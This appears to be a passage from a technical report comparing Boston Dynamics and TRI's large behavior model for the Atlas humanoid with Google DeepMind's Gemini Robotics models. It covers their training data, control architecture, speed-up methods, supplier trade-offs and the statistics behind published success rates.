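The drawback of carrying out actions in chunks is that the model reacts more slowly. In Chi and colleagues' tests, carrying out eight actions before predicting again worked best on most tasks, and much longer runs did worse. If a part slips from Atlas's hand just after a new chunk begins, the model may not respond for 0.8 seconds. A robot that starts to tip over can't wait that long, so MPC keeps measuring and correcting in the meantime, which lets the model run slowly.

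The time spans are the same as in TRI's LBM for a pair of robot arms fixed at a table, but the Atlas model predicts three times as many actions within them.

| | TRI's tabletop LBM | Atlas LBM |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Diffusion transformer | Diffusion transformer |
| Training method | Estimating noise | Flow matching |
| Cameras | Two around the table, two on each wrist | A stereo pair in the head |
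| Actions per second | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted chunk | 16 actions (1.6 s) | 48 actions (1.6 s) |
| Usually carried out | 8 actions (0.8 s) | 24 actions (0.8 s) |

Each action also takes more numbers to describe on Atlas. TRI's tabletop model uses 20 numbers per action, or 320 per chunk. Boston Dynamics has not published the figure for Atlas, but two grippers with seven joints each, one neck angle and five poses of six numbers each would make 45 per action, or 2,160 per chunk.

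### Pooling data from several robots

The team combined its demonstrations on Atlas with data from three other sources. The source most similar to Atlas is the Atlas Manipulation Test Stand, which has the same upper-body mechanics and software but no legs. It has 29 degrees of freedom, compared with 50 for the full robot. (The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and TRI use large behavior models to train Atlas humanoid* (2025), which summarized the post a day after it appeared, gave 78 for the full robot, so Boston Dynamics may have corrected the figure since.) The stand's data uses the same format as Atlas's but omits the torso and lower-body entries, so one policy can learn from both machines.

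Simulation is the second source of training data. Boston Dynamics runs the same teleoperation and control software on a simulated Atlas as on the real one, so operators can record demonstrations there too. The company called these simulated demonstrations a significant part of the data used to train the policies it runs on real robots. It also uses the simulator to test new software and compare policies, which would be slower and harder to repeat on hardware.

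The third source is what Boston Dynamics calls "TRI Ramen data." TRI uses the name TRI-Ramen for a collection of 545 hours of demonstrations covering 532 tasks. Of those hours, 468 come from real robots, 45 from simulation and 32 from people using handheld grippers without a robot. TRI's robots have two arms and simple grippers and don't walk. Atlas could learn from this data how to handle objects, but the examples of stepping and crouching had to come from Atlas itself or its simulation.

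Combining recordings from such different machines takes some adaptation. For example, when TRI added recordings of one-armed robots to its tabletop model, it filled in the missing arm's data with zeros and randomly varied which side the real arm was on. Boston Dynamics has not explained how it matched TRI's simple grippers to Atlas's seven-joint ones.

Boston Dynamics has not said how many hours of data it recorded on Atlas. Oitzman (2025) first put the company's teleoperation data at 20 hours in *From teleoperation to autonomy*, an article accompanying a podcast interview with Kuindersma, then issued a correction saying that the true amount was higher. Without a total, outsiders can't tell how much of Atlas's skill depends on TRI's data. The team could measure this by training the same network with and without that data, but it has not published such a test.

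### Learning to recover

Early Atlas policies failed to react to dropped parts and closed lids. Adding demonstrations of recovery fixed this by giving the robot examples to imitate. If the camera images show a part on the floor, the network outputs movements like those people made when they saw the same thing.

This makes it easier for a company to add behaviors. Boston Dynamics wrote that programming a new manipulation skill no longer takes an advanced degree and years of experience. But much of the effort moves to recording and checking, and someone has to think of the failures worth demonstrating. A policy that can pick up a dropped part won't necessarily be able to handle one that jams in a bin.

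Operators can find unanticipated failures by letting the policy run and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes a small humanoid whose operator watches through a headset and takes over as the policy begins to fail, so the recorded correction starts from a mistake the policy actually makes. Boston Dynamics said only that it demonstrated recoveries and retrained the policy, so its operators may or may not have intervened in this way.

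### Running faster than the operator

Operators tend to move slowly, and a robot that copies them is slow too. The Atlas policy predicts when each action should happen as well as what it should be, so engineers can speed the robot up by shortening the time between actions. At double speed, the 24 actions that normally take 0.8 seconds take 0.4. Boston Dynamics showed a policy running at two and three times the speed of the demonstrations, and reported that 1.5 to 2 times was generally possible "without significantly affecting policy performance" on both Atlas and the test stand. It gave no success rates for the different speeds.

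*AdaTempo* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the timing while the robot runs from those that change the demonstrations or targets before training. The Atlas team changed the timing while the robot was running, so it didn't have to retrain anything.

The speed-up is possible because operators don't use all the speed a robot has. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined standard recordings of a simulated robot arm and found that people used between a third and two thirds of the movement its controller allowed per time step. Speeding up the motion can use the rest, but beyond that limit the controller cuts the commands short, and the robot ends up somewhere other than where the policy's commands should have taken it.

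In Li and colleagues' simulation, this happened well before double speed. When they ran an unmodified policy for moving a can at twice its normal pace, successful attempts took only 13 percent less time, while the success rate fell by 26 percentage points. The controller was already near its limit when the arm carried the can, so most of the speedup came during the slow approach and grasp, at speeds the policy had not been trained on.

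Boston Dynamics' result is much better than that, plausibly because Atlas has powerful joints, its operators may leave more slack, and its MPC was built for fast movements such as parkour. But the company chose the tasks and published no failure counts, so 1.5 to 2 times is best read as its engineers' experience on those tasks.

Varying the speed may allow a robot to go faster. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached up to 3.2 times demonstration speed on real robot arms with a system that slowed down for delicate moments such as grasping. They also trained the policy on the positions the robot had reached rather than those the operator had commanded, and used a controller that follows its targets more closely. This approach takes more work than changing the timing of a finished policy.

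Computing time sets another limit because the robot has to receive a new chunk before the old one runs out. After Atlas has carried out 24 actions, the remaining 24 last 0.8 seconds at normal speed but only 0.4 at double speed. Boston Dynamics has not said how long its model takes to run.

Boston Dynamics acknowledged that the dynamics of a task sometimes make it impossible to speed up. A robot can spread its arms twice as fast to unfurl a tablecloth, for instance, but the cloth won't fall any faster.

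### Which partner supplied what

The method for learning skills came from TRI. *Diffusion Policy* has eight authors, and four of them, Siyuan Feng, Eric Cousineau, Benjamin Burchfiel and Russ Tedrake, also worked on the Atlas model. Boston Dynamics described the Atlas policy as building on TRI's LBMs. TRI also supplied the Ramen data, while Boston Dynamics supplied the robot, the test stand and the MPC. The post does not say which partner wrote the virtual-reality software or chose flow matching.

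By August 2025, though, Boston Dynamics was helping TRI build the model as well as lending it a robot. The post credits 16 contributors from Boston Dynamics and 15 from TRI. Six people from each organization worked on data, while ten from Boston Dynamics and nine from TRI built the model. Two of the three project leads, Lucas Manuelli and Pat Marion, worked for Boston Dynamics, and Cousineau was the third. The credits don't show who had which idea, but they suggest that Boston Dynamics' own staff had learned how to train and test this kind of model.

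With the shared interface, any policy that outputs hand, foot, torso, neck and gripper targets could in principle replace the LBM on the prototype, and MPC would still keep the robot upright. Boston Dynamics could therefore change its model supplier and keep the part of the system it had spent decades developing, though a new policy would need suitable training data.

### What demonstrations leave out

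An LBM depends on demonstrations, so a capable robot has an advantage. Kuindersma argued in the joint release that robots like Atlas present "the fewest barriers to data collection" for tasks that need precision, dexterity and whole-body strength. If a robot is too weak or stiff to do a task, operators can't use it to demonstrate that task, which limits the training data.

Some skills are hard to record even on Atlas. To catch or throw an object through a headset, the operator needs split-second timing. Skills that rely on touch are also difficult, because the operator gets tactile feedback from the robot but Boston Dynamics lists only images, proprioception and the prompt as inputs to the policy. If an operator feels a part slip and grips harder, the network is trained on the tighter grip with little sign of the reason for it. Boston Dynamics named fast manipulation and control of grip force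 through touch as goals for further research.

The team also hoped to use video filmed from a person's point of view, which can be recorded without a robot, and reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce better movements than any the operators had demonstrated.

Finally, the LBM does not plan long jobs. In the workshop video released with the post, one policy performed all three stages, but each stage began only when the policy received a new text prompt. A person or another program had to decide what came next. The team hoped that VLAs, among other models, would help Atlas with longer tasks and open-ended reasoning.

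## How Gemini Robotics turns instructions into movement

Atlas's large behavior model (LBM) needs a new prompt for each stage of a long job. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, the embodied reasoning model (ER) supplies such prompts to the vision-language-action model (VLA).

### From a general model to a robot's movements

DeepMind makes these models in stages, which it described in its first technical report on them, *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025). It started with Gemini 2.0, a general model that takes in text and images, and produced the ER model by training it further on embodied reasoning. DeepMind uses that term for relating objects and spatial ideas to the real world in ways a robot can use. It then built the VLA on the ER model by adding recordings of robot actions. An optional last stage specializes the VLA for a delicate task, such as folding an origami fox, or for a new robot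 body.

Much of embodied reasoning is finding things. If a user asks for the handle of a spoon, the model gives the handle's position in the image. It can also draw a box around a part, sketch a path for a gripper, suggest how to grasp an object from above, and match a point in one camera's view to the same point in another's. DeepMind wrote 400 multiple-choice questions to measure such skills. In one, the model sees a wrench and must choose how to move it so that it is ready to turn the nearest screw.

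The current version, ER 2, outputs only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Text can still move a robot through function calling, which Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists as a feature. A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that drives the robot to a named shelf. The model replies with a function's name and the values to use, and an ordinary program runs that function. In DeepMind's full system, the VLA is one of these functions, and the ER model calls it with a plain-language instruction.

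The VLA outputs a series of numbers that describe the robot's next actions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the version that runs on the robot takes text, images and proprioception as inputs. The Atlas LBM uses the same three kinds of input.

Gemini's general knowledge probably helps the VLA more with what to pick up than with how to move. A photograph of a watering can shows where the handle is, but not how far to lean or how hard to grip, so DeepMind still needs recordings from robots.

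The table shows the family as it stood in early December 2026. Gemma is Google's line of smaller models.

| | ER 2 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Reads the scene, plans, checks progress | Moves the robot | Moves the robot without a network connection |
| Built from | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini | Gemma, with techniques from Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| Output | Text, including function calls | Robot actions | Robot actions |
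| Who can use it | Any developer, as a preview | DeepMind's robot partners | Selected testers |

### An illustration: one instruction in a car factory

Suppose a supervisor tells a humanoid to load the brackets for the next three cars. This invented example is modeled on one in DeepMind's second technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), in which a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London and the ER model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast before choosing the clothes.

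1. The ER model calls a function that the factory's engineers have provided and gets the build order. The cars need a type A bracket, then a type C, then another A.
2. It examines the camera images and finds the bins of brackets and a cart with numbered slots.
3. It writes a plan and sends the VLA the first step: "Take a type A bracket from the blue bin and put it in slot 1."
4. The VLA breaks this into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the bracket. It may also write out simpler motions, such as "move the right hand to the left" or "close the hand."
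5. It outputs the movements as numbers. The robot's own controllers drive the motors and prevent collisions, and the VLA continues with fresh images.
6. The ER model checks whether the bracket is in slot 1. If it is, the second step follows. If the bracket is on the floor, the ER model tells the VLA to pick it up.

DeepMind has tested a similar job with the humanoid maker Apptronik at two Mercedes-Benz plants. The robot sorted metal brackets into containers while the ER model handled the workflow and the VLA controlled the arms and hands, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

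Splitting the work between two models adds ways for it to fail. If the ER model misidentifies a type C bracket as a type A, the VLA may accurately carry out the wrong step. If the ER model wrongly marks a step complete, the robot moves on and leaves a slot empty. But engineers can read the instructions that passed between the models and often see which one made the error. The Atlas LBM produces no written record between the prompt and the movement, so its engineers have to trace errors through video and sensor data.

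### The versions of 2025

Boston Dynamics first had access to the March 2025 models, which DeepMind has since replaced. DeepMind trained the VLA among them mainly on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot. The VLA could learn a new short task from as few as 100 demonstrations. DeepMind also made specialized versions for other robots, including Apptronik's humanoid Apollo, but later wrote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* that these could do little beyond variations of the tasks in their training.

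The first ER model could also control a robot without the VLA, either by writing code for it or by following the pattern of a few human demonstrations. Parada wrote that roboticists could connect the model to their existing low-level controllers. Boston Dynamics tested this model in 2025. It suited the company, which already had excellent controllers and was developing an LBM for Atlas with Toyota Research Institute (TRI).

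In June 2025, DeepMind added a VLA small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It was DeepMind's first VLA that outside developers could fine-tune, meaning train further on their own examples. Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* that a new task takes 50 to 100 demonstrations. DeepMind trained the model only for ALOHA robots, then adapted separate copies to a pair of Franka arms and to Apollo.

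Version 1.5 followed on September 25, 2025, and a single copy of its VLA could control all three kinds of robot. It also introduced the written reasoning in step 4 of the illustration, which DeepMind calls "thinking." Because it is hard to turn "sort the clothes by color" directly into joint movements, the model first breaks the request into short instructions, which is mostly a language problem, and then turns each instruction into a simple movement. In DeepMind's tests, the robots got further through multi-step tasks with thinking switched on. The ER model also gained the ability to look things up. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a robot that searches for the local recycling rules before sorting trash.

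DeepMind developed Motion Transfer, a new network design and training method, to share skills between robots, but described it only in outline. The researchers tested it by giving each robot tasks that only another robot's training data covered. They compared training the VLA on one robot's data, on all the robots' data, and on all the robots' data with Motion Transfer.

Models trained on data from only one robot did badly. The other results depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, so adding other robots' recordings seemed to help less on its own, and Motion Transfer made those recordings more useful. The humanoid had little data and gained the most from other robots' recordings, but Motion Transfer added less. The researchers suggested that the humanoid's body might be too different from the others for the method to align them well.

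Atlas is also a humanoid, but its hands differ from Apollo's. That result suggests that Atlas could benefit from recordings of other robots, but that Boston Dynamics would be unwise to count on skills transferring without new data from Atlas. Recordings of ALOHA and the Franka arms are also irrelevant to walking, since those robots have no legs.

Version 1.5 was DeepMind's latest VLA when Boston Dynamics announced the partnership in January 2026. Until then, DeepMind's models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tabletop tasks, as Parada acknowledged when she introduced the next version. Five months before the announcement, the Atlas LBM was already stepping, squatting and picking up parts. DeepMind's published work on whole-body control was therefore behind what Boston Dynamics already had with TRI. Boston Dynamics may have known of unreleased models, but the public record suggests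 it chose DeepMind for general knowledge and reasoning, and expected to help with the rest. That fits Rodriguez's request for "new kinds" of VLAs.

### The versions of 2026

Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind released on July 30, 2026, closed part of this gap with a VLA that could control a whole humanoid. The VLA could also control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom well enough to tie knots. In the main demonstration, someone asked Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Parada conceded that the robots still had to get faster.

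The new ER model could manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It was better at recognizing when a task begins and ends, which step 6 of the illustration depends on. It could also divide a job between two robots.

The on-device model also improved, but it is poorly suited to controlling all of Atlas. It can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. But Google DeepMind lists control of robots with many degrees of freedom among the model's weaknesses and excludes whole-body control from the scope of its safety evaluation. The product version of Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, so Boston Dynamics would probably have to use the larger VLA, limit the on-device model to part of the robot, or get a version that DeepMind hasn't released.

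Version 2.5, from November 10, 2026, is a new VLA. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, DeepMind tried it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. DeepMind's page for the model describes a robot that keeps its balance while it steps, squats and bends, instead of reaching from a fixed position.

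DeepMind also changed its development process by using Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, to create simulated training data from real scenes and analyze failed attempts, Gasgoo reports. Dotson (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that DeepMind credited Argon with helping robots learn more skills and learn them faster. If that holds up, progress in general AI can speed up robotics both by giving the VLA a better starting point and by doing some of the engineers' work. A robot maker that partners with DeepMind could get both benefits without building either model.

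### What DeepMind has not disclosed

DeepMind has published much less about its models' internals than Boston Dynamics and TRI published about theirs. It has not said how many parameters its VLAs have, so outsiders can't tell how much larger they are than the 450-million-parameter Atlas network.

The training data is also mostly private. DeepMind wrote that the robot recordings for version 1.5 covered thousands of tasks on ALOHA, Franka arms and Apollo, but didn't say how many hours they lasted or how much of the data came from each robot. For ER 2, DeepMind mentions the Gemini 3.5 training data and "additional datasets" for embodied reasoning. The card for the on-device model lists only images, text, and robot sensor and action data.

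For Atlas, one of the most important unknowns is how the VLA handles balance. DeepMind presents whole-body control as a capability of the model in its launch post for version 2 and on its page for 2.5, but doesn't specify whether the model's outputs go straight to the joints or to a separate controller that keeps the robot upright. Atlas uses model predictive control (MPC) to stay upright. If DeepMind's VLA outputs targets for the hands and feet, Boston Dynamics could keep MPC underneath it. If the VLA commands every joint directly, the two companies would have to decide which system should override the other when the robot starts to tip.

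One clue comes from *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on another humanoid, the small Chinese Unitree G1. Two of the researchers were from DeepMind. The model set target angles for the arms and hands, along with a walking velocity and a heading. A separate controller, trained through trial and error, turned these into commands for all the joints. The researchers stressed that the two layers depend closely on each other, because the same predicted movement can end differently depending on how the controller follows it, on delays and on contact with objects.

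This is the same basic division as on Atlas. The G1 model predicted 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, as the Atlas LBM does, but the G1 carried out the whole sequence before the next prediction, while Atlas usually carries out about half. The larger VLA may work differently. But the experiment shows that a Gemini model can run on top of someone else's balance controller, an arrangement that would preserve most of Boston Dynamics' earlier work.

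### Comparison with the Atlas LBM

The table compares the LBM of August 2025 with the Gemini Robotics family. The two are more than a year apart, so some differences may reflect progress in the field rather than a different approach.

| | Atlas LBM | Gemini Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Source of general knowledge | Mainly demonstrations on robots | Text, images and video, plus recordings of robots |
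| Demonstrations for a new task | Not published | As few as 50 to 100 for the first on-device model |
| Robots in the training data | Atlas, its legless test stand, a simulated Atlas, TRI's robots | ALOHA, Franka arms and Apollo (version 1.5) |
| Long jobs | A new prompt for each stage | The ER model plans and checks the steps |
| Where it runs | Not published | ER 2 over a network; On-Device 2 on the robot |
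| Who can change it | The joint team | DeepMind; testers can fine-tune the on-device model |

The clearest difference is general knowledge. A model built on Gemini may recognize "the part that goes behind the headlight" from repair manuals, without a demonstration that connects those words to the part. The difference would be smaller if the parts of the Atlas network that process images and text were also pretrained on internet data. Boston Dynamics did not say in its post whether they were.

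DeepMind's low demonstration counts cover only the last stage of training. Before those 50 or 100 examples, the model has already learned from an undisclosed amount of robot data. Boston Dynamics has not published a count per task for the LBM, so it is unclear whether Gemini Robotics needs fewer demonstrations. A fair test would train both models on the same Atlas demonstrations and count how many each needs, but neither company has published one.

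The number of demonstrations also varies with the difficulty of the task. Chen and colleagues recorded two hours of demonstrations on the G1 for each of three tasks, such as putting a bottle into a carrier while balancing. They judged that fine-tuning on these demonstrations alone did not make the robot reliable enough to deploy.

To transfer skills between robots, DeepMind and the team from Boston Dynamics and TRI each trained a single network on recordings from several robots, hoping it would learn something common to all of them. DeepMind used a wider range of robots and measured how much the mixed data contributed. Boston Dynamics and TRI had the advantage that recordings from the test stand need hardly any adaptation for Atlas.

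The ER model gives DeepMind a lead in planning, at least over what the Atlas team had shown. But an LBM can also work with a planner. The Atlas LBM takes text prompts and an ER model produces text, so the joint team could have put a planner above its policy without changing how the policy worked.

ER 2 runs on Google's servers, so a factory that uses it needs a dependable connection and must be willing to send images to Google. A lost connection matters less for a planner than for a balance controller, because the robot can stand and wait for its next instruction. DeepMind designed the on-device VLA for robots that can't wait for a network or don't have one. DeepMind also tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, so a manufacturer would need separate safeguards, such as Atlas's own system for detecting people.

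### Who can inspect and change the model

Boston Dynamics' engineers worked on the LBM themselves, so they could add the feet to the network's outputs when they wanted Atlas to walk. DeepMind's ordinary testers have much less freedom. In the G1 experiment, the researchers uploaded examples to a fine-tuning service and got back a policy they could run. They could not see the model's parameters, change how it learned, or find out the probability it assigned to a given action. Each upload restarted the training from DeepMind's original model.

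This rules out the usual forms of reinforcement learning, because they need that internal information. Chen and colleagues found a way around the problem:

1. They fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and let the robot try each task 100 times.
2. A second model, which they had trained to match human preferences, scored how well each moment of each attempt went.
3. They compared every short stretch of movement with others that began from a similar-looking situation. The top 30 percent got the label "positive" and the rest "negative."
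4. They uploaded the labeled attempts along with the demonstrations, so that the model learned what good and bad movements look like.
5. When they ran the new policy, they always asked for "positive" movements.

After two rounds, the robot succeeded nearly every time. A robot maker can therefore improve a closed model a good deal by choosing and labeling data. But the maker still depends on the supplier to keep the service running and the base model unchanged, since a new one could behave differently after the same fine-tuning. Safety engineers can test a closed model as often as they like, but they can't look inside it to find out why it failed.

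Boston Dynamics may not face these limits. As a research partner, it may well have closer access than a tester with an upload page.

### A change of method or of supplier

In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and TRI listed next steps that included improving VLAs through reinforcement learning and deploying "VLM/VLA architectures" for longer tasks and open-ended reasoning, along with work on touch, speed and new sources of data. A VLM, or vision-language model, such as DeepMind's ER model, takes in images and text and writes text. The joint team was already planning to use the same two kinds of model that make up Gemini Robotics less than five months before Boston Dynamics announced its partnership with DeepMind.

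It is unclear from the plans where those models would have come from. The plan to improve VLAs through reinforcement learning suggests that the team expected to train some itself, perhaps starting from a model released by another laboratory, but "deploying" could equally mean using a supplier's models. Boston Dynamics already had early access to DeepMind's ER model when it published the list, so the DeepMind partnership might have been one way of carrying out part of the plan.

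The main technical change is the starting point. LBMs were trained mostly on robot data, while Gemini Robotics builds on the knowledge of a large general model. It is therefore misleading to say that Boston Dynamics gave up LBMs because it came to believe in a different method.

That change makes the choice of supplier more important. Boston Dynamics and TRI could train the Atlas network together, but a company of Boston Dynamics' size could hardly afford to build a rival to Gemini. To use a model of that class in its robots, it had to get one from somebody else.

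Boston Dynamics could have adopted a VLA without DeepMind and kept control of the model. The company Physical Intelligence has released one, called π0.5, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Chen and colleagues compared π0.5 with the closed Gemini model on the G1, using the same demonstrations, and Gemini did substantially better. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the Gemini model's size or design. Their paper appeared six months after the partnership began and can't have influenced it, but it illustrates the choice Boston Dynamics faced between a stronger model that DeepMind controls and a weaker one that its own engineers could examine and modify.

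## What measured trials show about the two kinds of model

Nobody has published a test of Toyota Research Institute (TRI)'s large behavior model (LBM) and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics on the same robot. Each laboratory has measured success rates on its own machines and tasks. TRI tested whether training one policy on many tasks improves it, while DeepMind mostly compared new versions with older ones.

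### Why the number of trials matters

Suppose one policy succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts and another in 12 of 20. Their success rates, 75 and 60 percent, look quite different, but luck has a large effect on so few attempts. One common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 percent Wilson interval. For n attempts and an observed success rate p, it runs between the two values of:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), where z = 1.96

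Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 95 percent of the time. For 15 successes in 20, the formula gives 0.71 ± 0.18, or about 53 to 89 percent. For 12 in 20, it gives about 39 to 78 percent, so the second policy could still be better.

A direct test can sometimes separate two policies whose intervals overlap, as TRI's LBM team warned in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, but it doesn't separate the two in this example. If chance alone had divided the 27 successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. With 200 attempts per policy and the same success rates, the intervals would shrink to about 69–80 and 53–67 percent and no longer overlap. A four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about 150 attempts per policy.

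Many robotics experiments are much smaller than that. Russ Tedrake, who led TRI's side of the Atlas project, complained in 2024 about weak statistics in robotics papers. The 2025 study by TRI's LBM team is largely an attempt to use stronger statistics.

### How TRI tested its models

TRI pretrained its LBMs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, combining its own recordings of more than 500 tasks with public robot data. It then compared three kinds of policy, on real tabletop arms and in simulation:

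- a single-task policy, which learned one task from scratch
- a pretrained LBM with no further training
- a pretrained LBM that TRI had fine-tuned on the task in question

TRI kept the network design the same so any difference would come from the pretraining. The tasks ranged from picking up an object and putting it down to coring an apple and installing a bike rotor. TRI tested some under conditions like those in the training data and some under changed conditions, such as different objects.

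The tests gave each policy 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. The real-robot tests totaled about 1,800 attempts, and the simulated tests took about 19,000 for just the 16 tasks that were in the LBM's pretraining.

An evaluator ran every policy once from each starting arrangement of the objects, without knowing which policy was running. The policies ran in random order, which kept a change in lighting, for example, from favoring one of them. Before each attempt, the evaluator reset the objects by matching the live camera view to a picture of the intended arrangement.

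Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. TRI used the answers to calculate task completion, the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached. This measure distinguishes a policy that nearly finishes from one that does nothing. A second group checked about 27 percent of the answers and disagreed with the evaluators on 2.3 percent of the successes and 6.25 percent of the questions.

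Comparing k policies involves k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, so TRI made the significance threshold stricter as the number of pairs grew. For three policies, which make three pairs, the threshold for each pair is about 1.7 percent instead of the usual 5 percent.

The team did not make the same correction across tasks, so one false difference among 16 tasks would not be surprising. Its statistics also apply only to the trained copy of each policy that it tested. Training the same network again might have produced a somewhat better or worse policy, and the intervals don't include that variation.

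### Where pretraining helped and where it did not

The table shows how many comparisons found a significantly higher success rate for the fine-tuned LBM than for the single-task policy. "Familiar" tasks were in the pretraining data.

| Tasks and conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| Familiar tasks, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
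| New simple tasks, usual conditions | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| New simple tasks, changed conditions | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New complex tasks, usual conditions | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New complex tasks, changed conditions | Not tested | 1 of 5 |

When TRI pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned LBM performed better on both familiar and new tasks. Its advantage on individual familiar tasks was modest but grew when conditions changed. That matters for a factory, where lighting, bins and parts vary more than in a laboratory.

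On the complex tasks, success was often too rare to show which policy was better, but the fine-tuned LBM completed significantly more of the task in four of five cases on real robots, and in four of five in simulation under both conditions. For example, it sometimes set the breakfast table, which the single-task policy never did.

Pretraining also reduced the amount of data needed to learn a task. An LBM that TRI fine-tuned on 15 percent of the breakfast-table demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Across the five complex simulated tasks, the LBM needed less than 30 percent of the data to perform similarly to single-task policies. These results best support the Atlas project's central idea, that pretrained models let a robot learn new skills quickly. But the robots in the study stood at a table, so the results don't show that pretraining also reduces the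 data needed for whole-body skills.

In TRI's tests, the pretrained LBM was a good starting point for learning a task, but without fine-tuning it was no better overall than policies trained on a single task. In eight comparisons on real robots, the LBM without fine-tuning was significantly worse in three and indistinguishable in five. After the tests, TRI found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have lowered this model's performance.

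Fine-tuning could also go wrong. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned LBM succeeded in only 33.5 percent of runs, well below both other policies. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This problem disappeared under changed conditions. However, the fine-tuned LBM then did worse than the single-task policy at stacking plates, and TRI found no single cause.

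The team pretrained versions of the LBM on a quarter, half and all of the team's own tasks, and on all of them plus the public data. When it fine-tuned each version on just 15 percent of the demonstrations for a new task, performance rose significantly with each increase in pretraining data. With plenty of demonstrations for the new task, a smaller pretraining set might be enough. A robot maker with few recordings of a job therefore has the most to gain from a supplier with broad pretraining data. This is an argument for a partner like DeepMind, although TRI varied the amount of robot data, not the text and images that make Gemini unusual.

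*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), a later paper by TRI's researchers, examines which other kinds of data to mix into training. The researchers again had people check the quality of the evaluations, and the acknowledgments list five of these people.

### Gemini Robotics 2

DeepMind published 11 success rates when it launched Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells customer-service AI, republishes them all. One copy of the vision-language-action model (VLA) produced every result, on three combinations of robot and hand.

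| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
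| | Tool kitting | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The two highest gripper scores, 89.6 percent for insertion and 78.9 percent for kitting, are for Gemini Robotics 2, not the 2.5 version that followed in November. Kitting means gathering the items for a job into a set, so the 78.9 percent does not measure tool assembly. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the same numbers for the hands and grippers.

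The product version of Atlas has fingers, so the humanoid results are more relevant to it than the gripper-arm results. DeepMind conceded that handling objects with several fingers "remains challenging." Utomo concluded that extra degrees of freedom had made fine work worse, but the hands and the grippers did different tasks, and the gripper might also fail to seal a ziplock bag.

DeepMind's chart, as Utomo reproduced it, has no trial counts. The five results for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If that is right, the Wilson interval would be 20 to 55 percent for screwing in a bulb and 75 to 98 percent for unscrewing it, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain. But the intervals for tying a trash bag (27 to 63 percent) and using a dustpan (17 to 52 percent) would overlap heavily with the one for screwing in a bulb, so the order of the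 four harder tasks means little.

Even so, DeepMind was more open than most of its competitors. Utomo looked for similar figures from four other robotics developers and found that only Physical Intelligence had published any, which it gave as rates relative to a baseline. Figure had published videos but no success rates.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the 200-task evaluation

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. The success rate rose by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. The success-rate gains are relative, so a 30 percent gain could mean a rise from 40 to 52 percent. 凤凰网 noted that the gains came from laboratory tests.

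The same report by 智东西 lists seven individual results:

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

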